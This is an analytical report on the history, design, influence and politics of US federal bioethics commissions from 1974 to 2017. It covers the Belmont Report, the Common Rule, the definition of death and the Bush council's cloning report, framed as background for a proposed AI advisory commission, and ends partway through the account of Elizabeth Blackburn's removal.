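# What US presidential bioethics commissions suggest about a US commission for AI

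## What were the US bioethics commissions, and how did they work?

A bioethics commission is a temporary federal advisory body that studies ethical questions in medicine and biology and publishes recommendations it cannot enforce. The United States had seven between 1974 and 2017, three created by Congress and four by presidents, and has had none since. The members were mostly doctors, scientists, lawyers and professors who kept their regular jobs. The commissions considered questions such as how far scientists may experiment on people, when a patient counts as dead, and whether anyone should clone a human being. In July 2026, Senators Ted Cruz and Raphael Warnock introduced a bill, S. 5130, to create a similar commission to advise on AI and other technologies.

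### Tuskegee and the act of 1974

The commissions began with a scandal. From the early 1930s the US Public Health Service followed about 600 Black men in Tuskegee, Alabama, more than 400 of whom had syphilis. *Biomedical Ethics in U.S. Public Policy* (1993), a report by the Office of Technology Assessment, then Congress's research agency on technology, describes the study. Doctors recruited the men with promises of free treatment, food and burial. At first they gave them the standard treatment, mercury and arsenic compounds, when they had any. They also performed spinal taps without anaesthetic. Penicillin was the preferred drug by 1945, but the doctors withheld it long after that. Officials told draft boards not to induct the men, because army doctors would have treated them. The study stopped only after it made front-page news in 1972. By then Americans also knew that researchers had injected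 cancer cells into patients at a Brooklyn hospital and deliberately infected residents of the Willowbrook State School with hepatitis.

The health department (then Health, Education, and Welfare) acted first. In August 1972 an assistant secretary, Merlin DuVal, appointed a panel under Broadus Butler, the president of Dillard University. According to the National Library of Medicine's guide to the panel's papers, the panel was asked to decide whether the Tuskegee study was justified, whether it should continue, and whether the department's rules properly protected patients. The panel judged the study unethical and finished its work in April 1973. In the Tuskegee Syphilis Study Ad Hoc Advisory Panel's *Report on Charge III*, which dealt with the rules, the members insisted that they were not simply reacting to one objectionable project. On 30 May 1974, according to its *Protection of Human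 Subjects* (1978), the department issued basic regulations for the research it funded.

Congress went ahead anyway, and six weeks later the National Research Act became law. It created the National Commission, whose eleven members would report to the president and Congress as well as to the health secretary. The most likely reason Congress acted is that it distrusted the health department, which was offering to police itself and included the Public Health Service. Congress had also been considering the idea since 1968, when a Senate subcommittee held hearings on a possible commission on health science and society.

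Abortion politics had a similar effect. In 1973 the department proposed rules for research on human fetuses, which set off a furious argument. In the 1974 act, the U.S. Congress barred the secretary from funding research on living fetuses, except to save the fetus, until the new commission had made its recommendations. It gave the commission four months. The Office of Technology Assessment reports that the commission recommended something close to the department's draft, and that this time all sides praised it. The agency drew partly on a workshop of people who had served on these bodies, so its account may be somewhat favorable to them. Still, the episode illustrates how an outside body can win broader support for a proposal that officials have already written.

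### The seven bodies

| Body | Years | Created by | Who chose members | Members | Main subjects | Reports | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| National Commission | 1974–1978 | Statute | Health secretary | 11 | Research on human subjects | 10 | Completed its task; term ran out |
| 1980s President's Commission | 1980–1983 | Statute (1978) | President | 11 | Definition of death, end-of-life care, genetics, access to care | 10, plus a summary | Statutory authority expired |
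| Biomedical Ethics Advisory Committee | 1988–1989 | Statute (1985) | Board of 12 members of Congress | 14 | Planned: gene therapy, fetal research, feeding of dying patients | None | Board deadlocked; term expired |
| Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments | 1994–1995 | Executive order | President | 14 | Government radiation experiments, 1944–1974 | 1 | Delivered its report |
| NBAC | 1996–2001 | Executive order | President | Up to 18 | Cloning, stem cells, human subjects | 6 | Charter lapsed |
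| Bush council | 2001–2009 | Executive order | President | Up to 18 | Cloning, stem cells, enhancement, reproduction, ageing | 6, plus white papers and anthologies | New administration dissolved it |
| Obama commission | 2009–2017 | Executive order | President | 13 | Synthetic biology, genome sequencing, neuroscience, Ebola | 10 | Lapsed; no successor |

In *Summing Up* (1983), the chairman of the President's Commission counted nine reports, the proceedings of a workshop on whistleblowing, and a guidebook. Most later lists count the whistleblowing volume as a tenth report.

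The count of seven also depends on the definition. The encyclopedia entry *Bioethics Committees and Commissions* treats single-topic bodies separately and counts six general ones between 1974 and 2004. According to the staff of the Obama commission (formally the Presidential Commission for the Study of Bioethical Issues), President Clinton set up the radiation committee, a single-topic body, to investigate three decades of experiments, as well as officials' deliberate releases of radiation into the environment. The table leaves out the Ethics Advisory Board, a panel inside the health department from 1978 to 1980 that mostly looked at particular kinds of research.

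### From charge to recommendation

A commission's charge is the list of tasks in its founding law or order. The National Commission had to identify the basic ethical principles for research on people, turn them into guidelines, and recommend how the department should apply them. As part of this work, it had to consider where research ends and ordinary medical practice begins, how to weigh risks against benefits, how to select subjects, and what informed consent means in different settings. Congress also required separate studies of children, prisoners, people in mental institutions, fetuses and psychosurgery, and a study of the ethical, social and legal implications of biomedical advances in general. Congress allowed 24 months for everything except the fetal report, and later added a year. The commission set out the principles in the Belmont Report.

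Later bodies had more say over their topics. Congress gave the 1980s President's Commission a list of subjects and let the commission or the president add to it. Congress explicitly barred itself from adding subjects, to keep special interests from using the commission. President Carter's White House asked for a study of human genetic engineering, and the commission itself chose to study when patients may refuse life-sustaining treatment. NBAC, the Bush council and the Obama commission each got an early request from the government about a new technology (cloning, stem cells and synthetic biology respectively) and were otherwise fairly free to choose their topics.

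The next step was to gather evidence. The National Commission for the Protection of Human Subjects could hold hearings, take testimony and require any federal agency to hand over information. Activists broke up one hearing on psychosurgery. Members and staff also visited research sites, ran a large study of institutional review boards (the local committees that approve research on people), and paid outside scholars for papers. One such paper addressed a single clause of the commission's charge, on whether research principles should also govern federally supported health services. The paper drew on the commission's own draft principles of March 1976 and proposed a further study of civil-liberties violations in nursing homes.

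These papers seem to have mattered a good deal. In 1993, the sociologist Bradford Gray surveyed former members and staff about what had helped or hurt each report (*Bioethics Commissions*, 1995). The twelve people who answered for the National Commission cited papers and studies as a major help 47 times across the ten reports, more than any other factor. They cited public hearings 26 times.

The National Commission met in public every month, on a Friday and Saturday, with reporters in the room and a dinner on the Friday night. Its members ranged from Kenneth Ryan, the head of obstetrics and gynaecology at Harvard Medical School, to David Louisell, a law professor firmly opposed to abortion. The staff had a transcript within a few days of each meeting and used it to draft text based on what the members had agreed. They mailed the draft out ten days before the next meeting, where the members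 often went through it line by line.

The commissions usually produced recommendations that most or all members could sign. The National Commission published dissents when it had to, for instance on fetal research. The 1980s President's Commission deliberately made few specific recommendations and wrote mostly for a broad audience of doctors, judges and legislators. Bush's council under Leon Kass was an exception, because Kass preferred to lay out competing moral positions instead of pressing for agreement. No commission could compel anyone to adopt its advice, but the National Commission and the 1980s President's Commission had action-forcing authority, which legally required an agency to publish a recommendation and then either adopt it or give reasons for refusing.

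### In public and at arm's length

The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972, which covers outside groups that advise the executive branch, required the commissions to hold open meetings. According to Jason Schwartz's 2017 essay *A Broader Bioethics*, the executive branch also had to review and justify each commission's existence at regular intervals and keep its membership balanced. The public had a right to see the proceedings and materials and to comment in person or in writing. Some people involved with the National Commission worried at first about arguing over abortion in front of the press, but Gray found that people broadly came to think the audience had improved the work. Others see value in privacy. In 1993, the Institute of Medicine, a private body that also advises the government, was exempt from the act and held some of its committee meetings behind closed doors.

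Schwartz calls the relationship between the commissions and the government an "arms-length model". The government funds a commission, provides administrative support, answers questions and often suggests topics, but the members decide how to deliberate and what to recommend. He contrasts this with closer partnerships, in which advisers and officials work together day to day. Advice from such a partnership might fit the policymaker's problem better, but outsiders would have more reason to doubt its independence, and no national bioethics commission has tried one. Schwartz acknowledges that a drawback of the arm's-length model is that officials ignore or reject the advice fairly often.

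The National Commission had to fight for its independence. Congress had placed it administratively inside the health department, and it ended up at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's main funder of medical research and the agency whose research it was examining. NIH supplied a career official, Charles Lowe, as executive director. Lowe hired the staff, including two people from his own office, and was active in managing them. Within months the members concluded that he could not serve both NIH and the commission, and asked him to resign. After that, nobody doubted that the members controlled the commission. The Office of Technology Assessment still counted the commission's closeness to the department as one reason for its success, because the people who had to act on its recommendations were nearby.

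### Two ways to run a commission

Gray's comparison of the National Commission with the 1980s President's Commission is the best evidence on commission design, but he was an insider who had worked on the National Commission's staff and as a consultant to the President's Commission.

By law, the National Commission's members elected their own chair, and at their first meeting they chose Ryan, who knew the research world first-hand. President Carter appointed the chair of the 1980s President's Commission, Morris Abram, a lawyer who had helped Carter win the 1976 election. Abram's most relevant experience was as a patient who had received experimental treatment for a dangerous disease. He made up for this by hiring Alexander Capron, a legal scholar with a national reputation in medical ethics, as staff director. Capron recruited philosophers, lawyers, sociologists and doctors who specialized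 in the field, and was the main author of several reports.

Power shifted from the members to the staff between the National Commission and the 1980s President's Commission. At the National Commission, the members argued and the staff, many of them career civil servants, wrote down the result. At the President's Commission, the staff worked out positions and then tried to persuade the commissioners to accept them. Gray concludes that the National Commission's strength lay in its members and the President's Commission's in its staff.

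His survey only partly supports this. Respondents from the 1980s President's Commission cited the staff as a major help 56 times and the commission's composition 14 times, which fits. But National Commission respondents also cited the staff more often than the composition, 44 times to 31. Half of those respondents were former staff members, which may partly explain the result. It is safer to conclude that both commissions relied heavily on their staff, and that only the National Commission also had strong, engaged members.

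The National Commission kept the same eleven members throughout, except for two who died, while 21 people passed through the eleven seats of the 1980s President's Commission. Two of the latter's original members had to leave because the law barred federal employees, and in 1982, after Ronald Reagan's election, eight of the eleven seats changed hands while several reports were half finished. Gray thinks rotating terms are a mistake for a body trying to reach agreement on hard moral questions. The Office of Technology Assessment, however, reported broad support for rotation and quoted a former National Commission member who felt that the group's thinking had gone stale by the end. These views can be reconciled. Congress had staggered the President's Commission's terms at two, three and four years, and replacing a few members a year would probably have caused little trouble, but replacing eight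 in one year was close to starting again.

Both commissions cost little. The National Commission had no appropriation of its own and received about $5 million from the health department over its lifetime. It hired 16 staff in its first year. The 1980s President's Commission was an independent agency with an authorised budget of $5 million a year, which it had to negotiate with the White House budget office and Congress. It usually had about 20 staff and spent less than $4 million in total. Either arrangement would have let a hostile official put financial pressure on the commission, but Gray found no sign that anyone did. In 1993 the Office of Technology Assessment estimated that a new four-year commission with 15 members and 12 staff would cost about $1.9 million a year.

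### Statute or executive order

A president can create a commission quickly by executive order, without a vote in Congress. President Obama signed his order in November 2009, and the commission was at work by the following spring. By contrast, the 1980s President's Commission first met 14 months after Congress created it, and the failed congressional committee took more than three years.

A president can end a commission that a president created without Congress. In 1993 President Clinton ordered the government to eliminate at least a third of the advisory bodies that no statute required. NBAC, the Bush council and the Obama commission each ended in a year when a new president took office. A statute gives Congress a stake in a commission's work and lets Congress place duties on agencies that remain in force when White House priorities change. Only commissions backed by statute have had action-forcing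 authority.

But a statute alone doesn't give a commission much protection. The congressional committee was established by statute, and it expired in 1989 without issuing a report. A regulation offers even less protection. The health department's rules required an Ethics Advisory Board to review research on in vitro fertilisation before the department could fund it. The department still disbanded the board in 1980, after Congress persuaded it to divert the board's money to the 1980s President's Commission. Federal funding for that research stayed blocked because there was no board to review it.

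In *Free the National Bioethics Commission*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, the bioethicist Arthur Caplan argued that a commission is truly independent only if it lasts for years, employs capable professionals, has enough money for research and can count on both parties. He thought the Clinton and Bush bodies had few of these. The Obama commission last met at the end of August 2016 and formally existed into 2017. No president has appointed another since.

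## When did their advice change law or practice?

The commissions' advice clearly changed the federal rules for research on people, the legal definition of death in most states, and how courts and hospitals handle decisions to stop life support. Most of their other reports had smaller effects, or none that anyone can trace. The Belmont Report is the commissions' most famous report, but it influenced the wording of the research rules less than its reputation suggests.

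### The Belmont Report and the research rules

The National Commission worked out the core of the Belmont Report in February 1976, during four days of discussion at the Smithsonian Institution's Belmont Conference Center, and kept debating it at monthly meetings. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) still publishes the text as *Read the Belmont Report*. It sets out three principles, all of which the Tuskegee study had violated. Respect for persons means letting people decide for themselves and protecting those who cannot, and in practice it calls for informed consent. Beneficence means avoiding harm, maximizing a study's benefits and minimizing its risks, which calls for an assessment of risks and benefits. Justice means sharing the burdens and benefits of research fairly, which calls for fair selection of subjects.

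The commission admitted that the principles would not settle every case, and gave prisoners as an example. Respect for persons seems to require letting prisoners volunteer for research like anyone else. But prison life may put subtle pressure on them to volunteer, in which case the same principle seems to require protecting them.

Belmont contained very little that an official could turn into a regulation. Unlike most of the commission's other reports, it made no specific recommendations to the health secretary, and the commission asked only that the department adopt the whole text as a statement of policy. The department published it for comment on 18 April 1979, almost five years after issuing its first basic regulations on human research, so Belmont did not introduce consent or outside review. It explained why the rules existed and gave the review boards a common vocabulary. All twelve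 of Gray's respondents from the National Commission thought it had significantly influenced bioethics, and nine thought it had a critical impact on public policy. Some were uneasy about its success, and one complained that the three principles had become a "mantra".

The commission's other reports did more to shape the regulations. Its fetal research report ended the congressional ban on funding, and the department issued rules on fetal research in 1975, on prisoners in 1978, and on children in 1983. The department also drew on the report on institutional review boards in a general revision of its regulations in January 1981. But it never adopted the rules it had proposed for people in mental institutions, although former members and staff still thought the commission's advice on this group was sound.

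Institutions adopted the rules because Congress had tied them to research funding, and a university that ignored them risked its grants. The *National Research Act* (1974) directed the health secretary to require a review board at every institution that applied for a grant or contract for research on people. Many institutions already had one because the Public Health Service had asked for this kind of review since 1966. The boards that would apply the commission's advice were therefore in place when it arrived.

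Another of the commission's reports, *Ethical Guidelines for the Delivery of Health Services*, allows a rough comparison. In it, the commission tried to apply the Belmont principles to federal health programs, which had no similar network of boards. Ten of Gray's twelve respondents said the report was collecting dust. The lack of boards is probably only part of the reason, since the commission's members had little expertise or interest in the subject and Gray thinks the report was perfunctory.

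### A duty to answer

The 1974 act set deadlines for the health secretary to respond to the National Commission's recommendations. The secretary had 60 days after receiving a recommendation to publish it in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, and invite comments. Within 180 days of publication, the secretary had to decide whether the proposed action was appropriate for protecting research subjects. If the secretary decided it was, he or she had to act as quickly as feasible. If not, he or she had to publish that decision with adequate reasons.

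This duty bound only the health secretary. *Public Law 95-622* (1978), which created the 1980s President's Commission, kept the two deadlines and extended the duty to every federal agency. Agencies also had to notify the commission of their decisions, and the commission had to list its recommendations and the agencies' actions in an annual report.

The 1980s commission's former staff director later judged this power weaker than it looked. If an agency missed a deadline, the commission could do nothing unless Congress was annoyed enough to step in. Once the commission closed, nobody was left to press for an answer.

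The Common Rule, the shared federal regulation on human research, is an example of this. In December 1981 the President's Commission recommended that all federal agencies adopt the HHS regulations as a common core, with whatever compatible additions they needed. Twenty-three other federal bodies supported or regulated research at the time. The chairman, Morris Abram, told the president that the commission wanted no major changes to the substance of the rules. The commission asked for a 180-day timetable and suggested that Congress legislate if the agencies were slow.

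HHS published the recommendation on 29 March 1982, so a decision was due by late September. The White House science office gave the government's formal response in June 1986, when it published the *Proposed Model Federal Policy for Protection of Human Subjects* (1986) in the Federal Register. The response was more than three and a half years late, and the commission had closed in 1983. An interagency committee had spent much of that time drafting a model policy and getting every agency head to agree to it. The proposal received more than 200 comments, and a revised version in November 1988 received 66 more.

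Fifteen departments and agencies issued the same rule on 18 June 1991, nine and a half years after the commission's report. The Federal Register notice, *Federal Policy for the Protection of Human Subjects* (1991), describes the rule as carrying out the 1981 recommendation, and its background section does not mention Belmont. The rule kept review as a condition of funding, so an agency could not support a covered study until the institution certified that a review board had approved it. The Food and Drug Administration, which regulates far more research than it funds, amended its own rules to match as closely as its statute allowed.

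The agencies did not accept every recommendation. The commission wanted institutions to spell out how they would report and investigate misconduct. The 1988 draft included a version of this, but the agencies removed it after universities and others objected that review boards should not act as police and that separate misconduct rules already existed.

It is hard to say how much the duty to respond contributed. Gray thinks it was particularly important for the National Commission's regulatory proposals, but none of his respondents from that commission mentioned it when explaining their successes. He suggests they may have taken it for granted. Some respondents from the 1980s commission blamed the lack of such a duty for the failure of their report on research injuries, but they seem to have misremembered, because the 1978 law contains one. At most, the record supports the claim that the duty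 got proposals onto an agency's agenda and eventually produced a public answer, though not necessarily a quick or favorable one.

### Death, dying and gene splicing

The 1980s commission had some of its largest effects where no federal agency had to respond. By 1981 doctors could keep a patient's heart and lungs working after the brain had stopped, and state laws differed on whether such a patient was dead. *Defining Death* endorsed a model statute that the commission had worked out with medical and legal organizations. Under the statute, a person is dead when either circulation and breathing, or all functions of the entire brain, have irreversibly stopped. Most states adopted this definition.

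Some of the commission's own staff told Gray that parts of the report's argument were incoherent and that the leadership had suppressed dissent to protect an emerging agreement. They may well have been right about the philosophy, but the agreement was also why the report influenced the law. Doctors and lawyers had already been moving toward this definition, and the commission gave legislators a respectable text to copy. One respondent said the report had "accelerated statutory uniformity", which is probably more accurate than saying that the commission changed the law by itself.

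*Deciding to Forego Life-Sustaining Treatment* (1983), which grew out of the work on *Defining Death*, addressed a question that was still very controversial. Some commissioners initially believed that doctors must never withdraw life support. They changed their minds as they discussed other aspects of care, starting from the shared view that patients could refuse treatment that offered nothing they valued. Twelve of the fourteen people who answered Gray's survey for this commission said the report had a critical impact on policy, and mentioned court decisions, state laws and hospital rules. Gray found 36 citations of the report in court cases, more than for all the commission's other reports combined.

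The evidence that *Splicing Life* (1982) changed law or practice is weaker. In 1980 the country's three main Protestant, Jewish and Catholic organizations warned the White House of "fundamental dangers" in human genetic engineering, and President Carter's science adviser referred the question to the commission. The commission separated realistic developments from remote ones and proposed ways for existing agencies to oversee the field. NIH then set up a subcommittee to review human gene therapy, and Gray's respondents gave the report some credit for that. People close to the commission also believed that the report calmed the debate and prevented harsh restrictions. That is plausible, but nobody can know what Congress would have done without the report. Only three of the fourteen respondents said it had a critical impact on policy, and some thought its tone had been too "soothing".

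### Recommendations that went nowhere

In 1982 the President's Commission reported on compensation for people injured in research, but HHS did not adopt its recommendations. Gray's respondents praised the analysis, though some found the final proposals indecisive. They said the recommendations failed mainly because the commission had found few injuries and the research establishment was opposed. No outside group was pushing for the change, so HHS could drop the matter without political consequences. Federal research offices have also failed to act on later promptings.

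*Securing Access to Health Care* (1983) had little effect on policy either. The commission argued that society has an obligation to ensure fair access to care, and the report influenced how bioethicists discussed the subject. But acting on it would have required large changes to how Americans pay for care, and the new administration was moving in the opposite direction. *Making Health Care Decisions* (1982), on informed consent, called on doctors and patients to share decisions, but no particular official could make them do so.

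Gray concludes that even a careful report is easy to ignore when entrenched interests control the change and nobody influential wants it, or when the recommendation has no clear target. He adds that both commissions' early reports were the most likely to be adopted, because members and staff were still around to follow up.

### NBAC and the Obama commission

The later commissions had no power to force the government to act. After scientists announced the cloning of Dolly the sheep in February 1997, President Clinton gave the National Bioethics Advisory Commission (NBAC) 90 days to report on human cloning. He barred federal funding for it in March, before NBAC had finished. In June, NBAC concluded that trying to create a child by cloning would be morally unacceptable at that time, mainly because it was unsafe. It recommended keeping the funding ban and passing a law against such attempts,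 with an expiry date so that Congress would have to reconsider. Clinton sent Congress a bill within days, but Congress did not pass it. NBAC's advice therefore supported the existing funding ban but did not change the law. The Bush council took up cloning again in 2002.

NBAC proposed much broader changes in its 2001 report on research involving human participants. It recommended federal protection for everyone who takes part in research, whoever pays for the study, and a single independent office to oversee the system. These changes would have removed a basic limit of the Common Rule, which applies to federally funded research. Congress did not create the office, and when the agencies revised the Common Rule in 2017, they still did not extend it to all private research. NBAC had almost no time to argue for its proposals because it published the report in August 2001 and its charter expired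 that October.

President Obama asked his commission to study synthetic biology in May 2010, after the J. Craig Venter Institute announced a bacterium that ran on a laboratory-made genome. The commission reported that December. It proposed "prudent vigilance," which meant better coordination by the White House, regular review of the risks, and checks before anyone released synthetic organisms into the environment. It did not recommend a moratorium or a new agency. The government introduced neither, but that would probably have happened even if the commission had never met. Environmental groups that wanted a moratorium saw the report as a missed chance.

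The Guatemala investigation was a fact-finding task. In the 1940s, US government researchers had deliberately exposed about 1,300 Guatemalan prisoners, soldiers, psychiatric patients and sex workers to sexually transmitted diseases. Obama apologized to Guatemala's president in October 2010 and then asked the commission to establish what had happened. Its 2011 report, *"Ethically Impossible"*, gave a detailed public account and concluded that the researchers had violated basic ethical standards of their own time. The investigation succeeded in establishing the facts, but it did not bring the victims compensation, and a federal judge dismissed their lawsuit against US officials in 2012.

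In a companion report, *Moral Science*, the commission recommended that the government study whether it needed a national system to compensate people injured in research. The 1980s commission had raised the same issue 29 years earlier. The government still did not set one up.

### How much influence did they have?

Schwartz considers only two reports, Belmont and *Defining Death*, "indisputably transformative" for public policy. Supporters of the commissions make broader claims. In a letter asking the White House to appoint a new commission, the presidents of two of the National Academies (2022) credited past ones with helping to produce the rules on human testing and organ donation. The claim about human testing is well founded. The letter offers no evidence for the claim about organ donation, although the definition of death obviously matters for it.

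Counting citations is one way to test such claims. Gray searched legal, medical and government databases up to about 1993 for references to the 1980s commission's reports. The table compares his counts with the views of his fourteen respondents and with what happened.

| Report | Court cases | Federal Register | Medical journals | Law reviews | Respondents who saw a critical policy impact | What happened |
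|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Defining Death* | 7 | 0 | 50 | 13 | 13 | Most states adopted the definition |
| *Protecting Human Subjects* | 0 | 37 | 2 | 0 | 2 | Common Rule, 1991 |
| *Deciding to Forego Life-Sustaining Treatment* | 36 | 5 | 105 | 71 | 12 | Influenced courts and hospital policies |
| *Making Health Care Decisions* | 7 | 3 | 34 | 31 | 6 | No specific policy change |
| *Splicing Life* | 0 | 11 | 0 | 15 | 3 | Helped lead to NIH review of gene therapy |
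| *Securing Access to Health Care* | 0 | 0 | 21 | 22 | 4 | Little or no policy change |
| *Compensating for Research Injuries* | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | HHS did not adopt it |

*Protecting Human Subjects* (1981) led to the Common Rule, but scholars barely cited it. Two years after the Common Rule came out, five of the fourteen respondents said the report was collecting dust. According to Gray, this was because its key recommendation was easy to agree on and involved no interesting moral problem. Scholars cited *Securing Access* far more often, though it changed almost nothing in policy. Journal citations mostly measure whether academics found a report useful, which is a different kind of influence from changing policy.

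The official counts have problems too. All 37 Federal Register citations stem from a single recommendation, since the same action can appear there many times. A court may also cite a report without following it. Gray lists three Supreme Court citations for *Deciding to Forego*, one of which is in *Rust v. Sullivan*, a case about abortion counselling in federally funded clinics rather than the care of dying patients. His searches left out state legislation, where *Defining Death* had its main effect, and the databases started too late to cover the first reactions to the National Commission.

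Gray argues more broadly that success depends on the criterion and on how long one waits to judge. A legislator may welcome a report that breaks a deadlock while a philosopher finds it badly argued, and a report that fails at first may shape the debate decades later. Schwartz similarly argues that commissions also influence which ethical questions officials and scholars take seriously. These are fair objections to a simple count of successes, but they also make the commissions' influence almost impossible to disprove, because a supporter can always say that an ignored report affected the discussion or will have its effect later.

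A stricter test is whether a commission recommended something specific and a government or court then did it, with some sign that the advice mattered. About six of the twenty reports from the National Commission and the 1980s President's Commission pass: those on fetuses, children, review boards, uniform research rules, life support and the definition of death. Belmont doesn't pass, because it mostly influenced how people reasoned about the rules. Schwartz's count of two therefore looks too low for policy change in general, but is reasonable if "transformative" means changing how a whole field works. None of the NBAC and Obama commission reports described above clearly passes.

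## Were the commissions political, and did it matter?

People who call the commissions political can mean that politicians chose members for their views, that members bent their conclusions to suit a president, or that politicians closed a commission or left it empty because they did not want its advice. Politicians did often choose members partly for their views, but some of those commissions still did good work. There is less evidence that members bent their conclusions. The most damage came from closing commissions or leaving them empty, which both parties have done.

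### Divided commissions that worked

Politicians took an interest in the National Commission from the start. Senators Edward Kennedy, a liberal Democrat, and James Buckley, a conservative, had negotiated the compromise behind the freeze on fetal research funding. According to Gray, both then visibly influenced the choice of its members. The members disagreed deeply about abortion, but neither side could complain that the other had picked all of them.

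The commissioners handled their disagreements by looking for recommendations they could agree on, and worried less about agreeing on the reasons. Two people who disagree about the moral status of a fetus can still agree on which experiments the government should fund. Eleven of Gray's twelve respondents thought the fetal research report had a critical impact on policy, although there were complaints that it had not permanently settled the dispute.

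The 1980s President's Commission is a harder test, because President Reagan replaced most of its members before it had finished. Gray writes that the new members' political qualifications were stronger than their substantive ones. How much this mattered depended on the subject. Some respondents said that Reagan's appointees had watered down *Securing Access to Health Care*, and eight of the fourteen named White House politics as a negative influence on it. Only one said so about *Deciding to Forego Life-Sustaining Treatment*, which came out the same year and became the commission's most influential report. This is probably because the parties already disagreed about who should pay for health care, but had no fixed positions on when a doctor may turn off a ventilator.

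The access report is the best evidence that a change of president altered a commission's conclusions. But nine of the fourteen respondents were former staff members, and some may have been defending their own drafts, so the evidence isn't neutral.

Alexander Capron, the commission's staff director, views turnover more favorably in *Building the Next Bioethics Commission* (2017). He argues that new members connect a commission to the current administration and give its drafts an early test, because the drafts have to persuade people who did not help write them. The report on life-sustaining treatment did persuade the new members.

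### A committee that Congress could not fill

In 1985 Congress decided to run a bioethics body itself. The Biomedical Ethics Advisory Committee would answer to a board of twelve members of Congress, split evenly between the chambers and the parties. The Office of Technology Assessment reports that congressional leaders took nearly a year to appoint the board, and that the board then took about two and a half years to appoint the committee. Abortion was one reason for the delay. Hostetler's *Split on Abortion Delays Bioethics Panel* reported that the board had chosen the twelve expert members but could not agree on the two lay members, and that this disagreement was holding up a study of fetal research.

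The committee first met in September 1988, less than a week before its authority was due to expire, and met again in February 1989. Soon afterwards the senators on the board deadlocked over a chairman, splitting by party and over abortion rights. Congress cut the committee's budget and barred it from spending money until every seat was filled. The committee had two full-time staff and never published a report. *Past Commissions*, the Bush council's web page on its predecessors, also attributes the committee's end to a deadlock over abortion followed by frozen funds. It dates the end to 1990, while the Office of Technology Assessment gives September 1989.

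Either side could block everything on an evenly split board, even though the split looked fair. The National Commission had also faced a divided Congress, but the health secretary appointed its members, so a deadlock in Congress could not keep the seats empty. Supporters of fetal research also needed a report, because the funding freeze would last until they got one. In 1989 neither side seems to have had much to lose if the committee failed.

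Abortion politics also affected two narrower panels at NIH. In 1988 the health department froze funding for research that transplanted fetal tissue from induced abortions, and NIH asked 21 advisers whether to allow it. They voted 17 to 4 that the research was acceptable with safeguards, and the NIH director agreed. The health secretary extended the freeze indefinitely anyway, and President Clinton lifted it in January 1993.

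Clinton then rejected a panel's advice himself. In 1994 a panel on embryo research recommended letting scientists create embryos for some studies, and he refused within hours. *What's the Use?*, an article on how politicians use commissions, argues that the panel still helped him, because he could take a more conservative position than the panel on the most controversial point and adopt many of its other recommendations. Neither panel had tailored its advice to the administration, but both had their advice rejected on the question that opponents of abortion cared about most.

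### Kass and the cloning report

President Bush created the President's Council on Bioethics in November 2001, and critics accused him of stacking it with conservatives before it had met. Its chairman, Leon Kass, wanted a "richer bioethics". Bush had ordered the council to inquire into the "human and moral significance" of new science, and Kass took this seriously. Council members were due to discuss a short story by Richard Selzer the day after they released their first report. Kass also had no interest in agreement for its own sake. When he presented the report, he warned reporters not to write that the council had failed to reach consensus, because it had never tried to (President's Council on Bioethics, *Fifth Meeting*, 2002).

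The members spent twelve 90-minute sessions on cloning before issuing their report, *Human Cloning and Human Dignity* (2002). They distinguished two uses of one technique, in which a scientist replaces the nucleus of an egg with the nucleus of a body cell to produce a cloned embryo. In "cloning-to-produce-children", a doctor would transfer the embryo to a woman's uterus. In "cloning-for-biomedical-research", scientists would study the embryo or take it apart for its stem cells.

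Every member of the Bush council opposed cloning to produce children. NBAC had opposed it in 1997 mainly because it was unsafe at the time. The Bush council went further and argued that even experiments to make it safer would be unethical. It also raised concerns about a cloned child's sense of identity, parents treating children as manufactured products, and a new eugenics.

On research cloning, the two sides wrote separate briefs, each in the first person plural. Supporters argued that the duty to relieve suffering outweighed the moral objections, and most of them would have allowed research only in an embryo's first fourteen days. Opponents argued that it is wrong to create human life in order to destroy it, even for a good purpose. Each side had to explain what people owe to the embryo, to the sick and to society as a whole. The members then considered seven policies, ranging from professional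 self-regulation to a ban on all human cloning, and settled on two:

- Ten members, including Kass, recommended banning cloning to produce children and placing a four-year moratorium on research cloning, whether public or private money paid for it. They also wanted a federal review of embryo research and related practices.
- Seven members recommended the same ban, but would have let research cloning go ahead under federal regulation.

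An eighteenth member missed most of the meetings and took no position, according to CBS News' *Bush Advisers Reject Cloning Ban*.

The ten-to-seven vote conceals a three-way split. Michael Sandel, a Harvard professor on the council, gave the members' individual preferences at the July meeting.

| Preferred policy on research cloning | Members | Recommendation they joined |
|---|---|---|
| Ban | 7 | Four-year moratorium |
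| Moratorium | 3 | Four-year moratorium |
| Permit with regulation | 7 | Permit with regulation |

Ten of the seventeen members rejected an outright ban, and ten also supported a moratorium. Elizabeth Blackburn, a cell biologist in the minority, later objected in the Washington Post (*A 'Full Range' of Bioethical Views Just Got Narrower*, 2004) that a late change to the question had turned a minority for a ban into a majority for a moratorium, which the council had not discussed in its meetings.

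The numbers fit her account, but they do not show that anyone rigged the vote. Members in the middle had their own reasons for wanting a moratorium. The psychiatrist Paul McHugh thought research on cloned cells was permissible but feared that it would turn some women into "egg factories". Rebecca Dresser, a law professor, thought the country was not ready to decide. Members who wanted a ban then accepted the moratorium as second best. One of them, Gilbert Meilaender, said openly that he would have preferred "a lasting no" to all human cloning.

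Bush favored a permanent ban on all human cloning, which the House of Representatives had already passed in July 2001. His council did not recommend one, and PBS (2002) reported that its split advice appeared to undercut his campaign for the ban. Sandel, who had voted with the minority, said the report should end the charge that the council was stacked. Michael Gazzaniga and Janet Rowley, scientists who had also voted with the minority, praised the openness of the discussions, though Rowley complained that the council had too few scientific experts. Their praise carries more weight than Kass's would, because they had lost the vote. The evidence does not support the charge that members bent their conclusions in this report to suit the president.

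Congress adopted neither recommendation. The House passed a total ban again in 2003, but the Senate never did. Congress did not even outlaw cloning to produce children, although the council described opposition to it in Congress as unanimous. This was because a law against one use of cloning had to take some position on the other. Many opponents of research cloning would not accept a law that left it legal, and its supporters would not accept one that banned it. The Witherspoon Council, a later private group, set out the opponents' reasoning in The New Atlantis' *Executive Summary of The Threat of Human Cloning*, arguing that a law against only transferring cloned embryos to a womb would in effect require scientists to destroy the embryos.

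### Blackburn's removal

By Blackburn's account, the director of the White House personnel office told her on 27 February 2004 that the White House had decided to "make changes" and that her term was over. The White House also ended the term of William May, a theologian who had voted with her, and appointed three new members, none of them a biomedical scientist. Blackburn described them as a surgeon who wanted a larger place for religious values in public life, a political philosopher who had praised Kass's work, and a political scientist who had called research that destroys embryos "evil".

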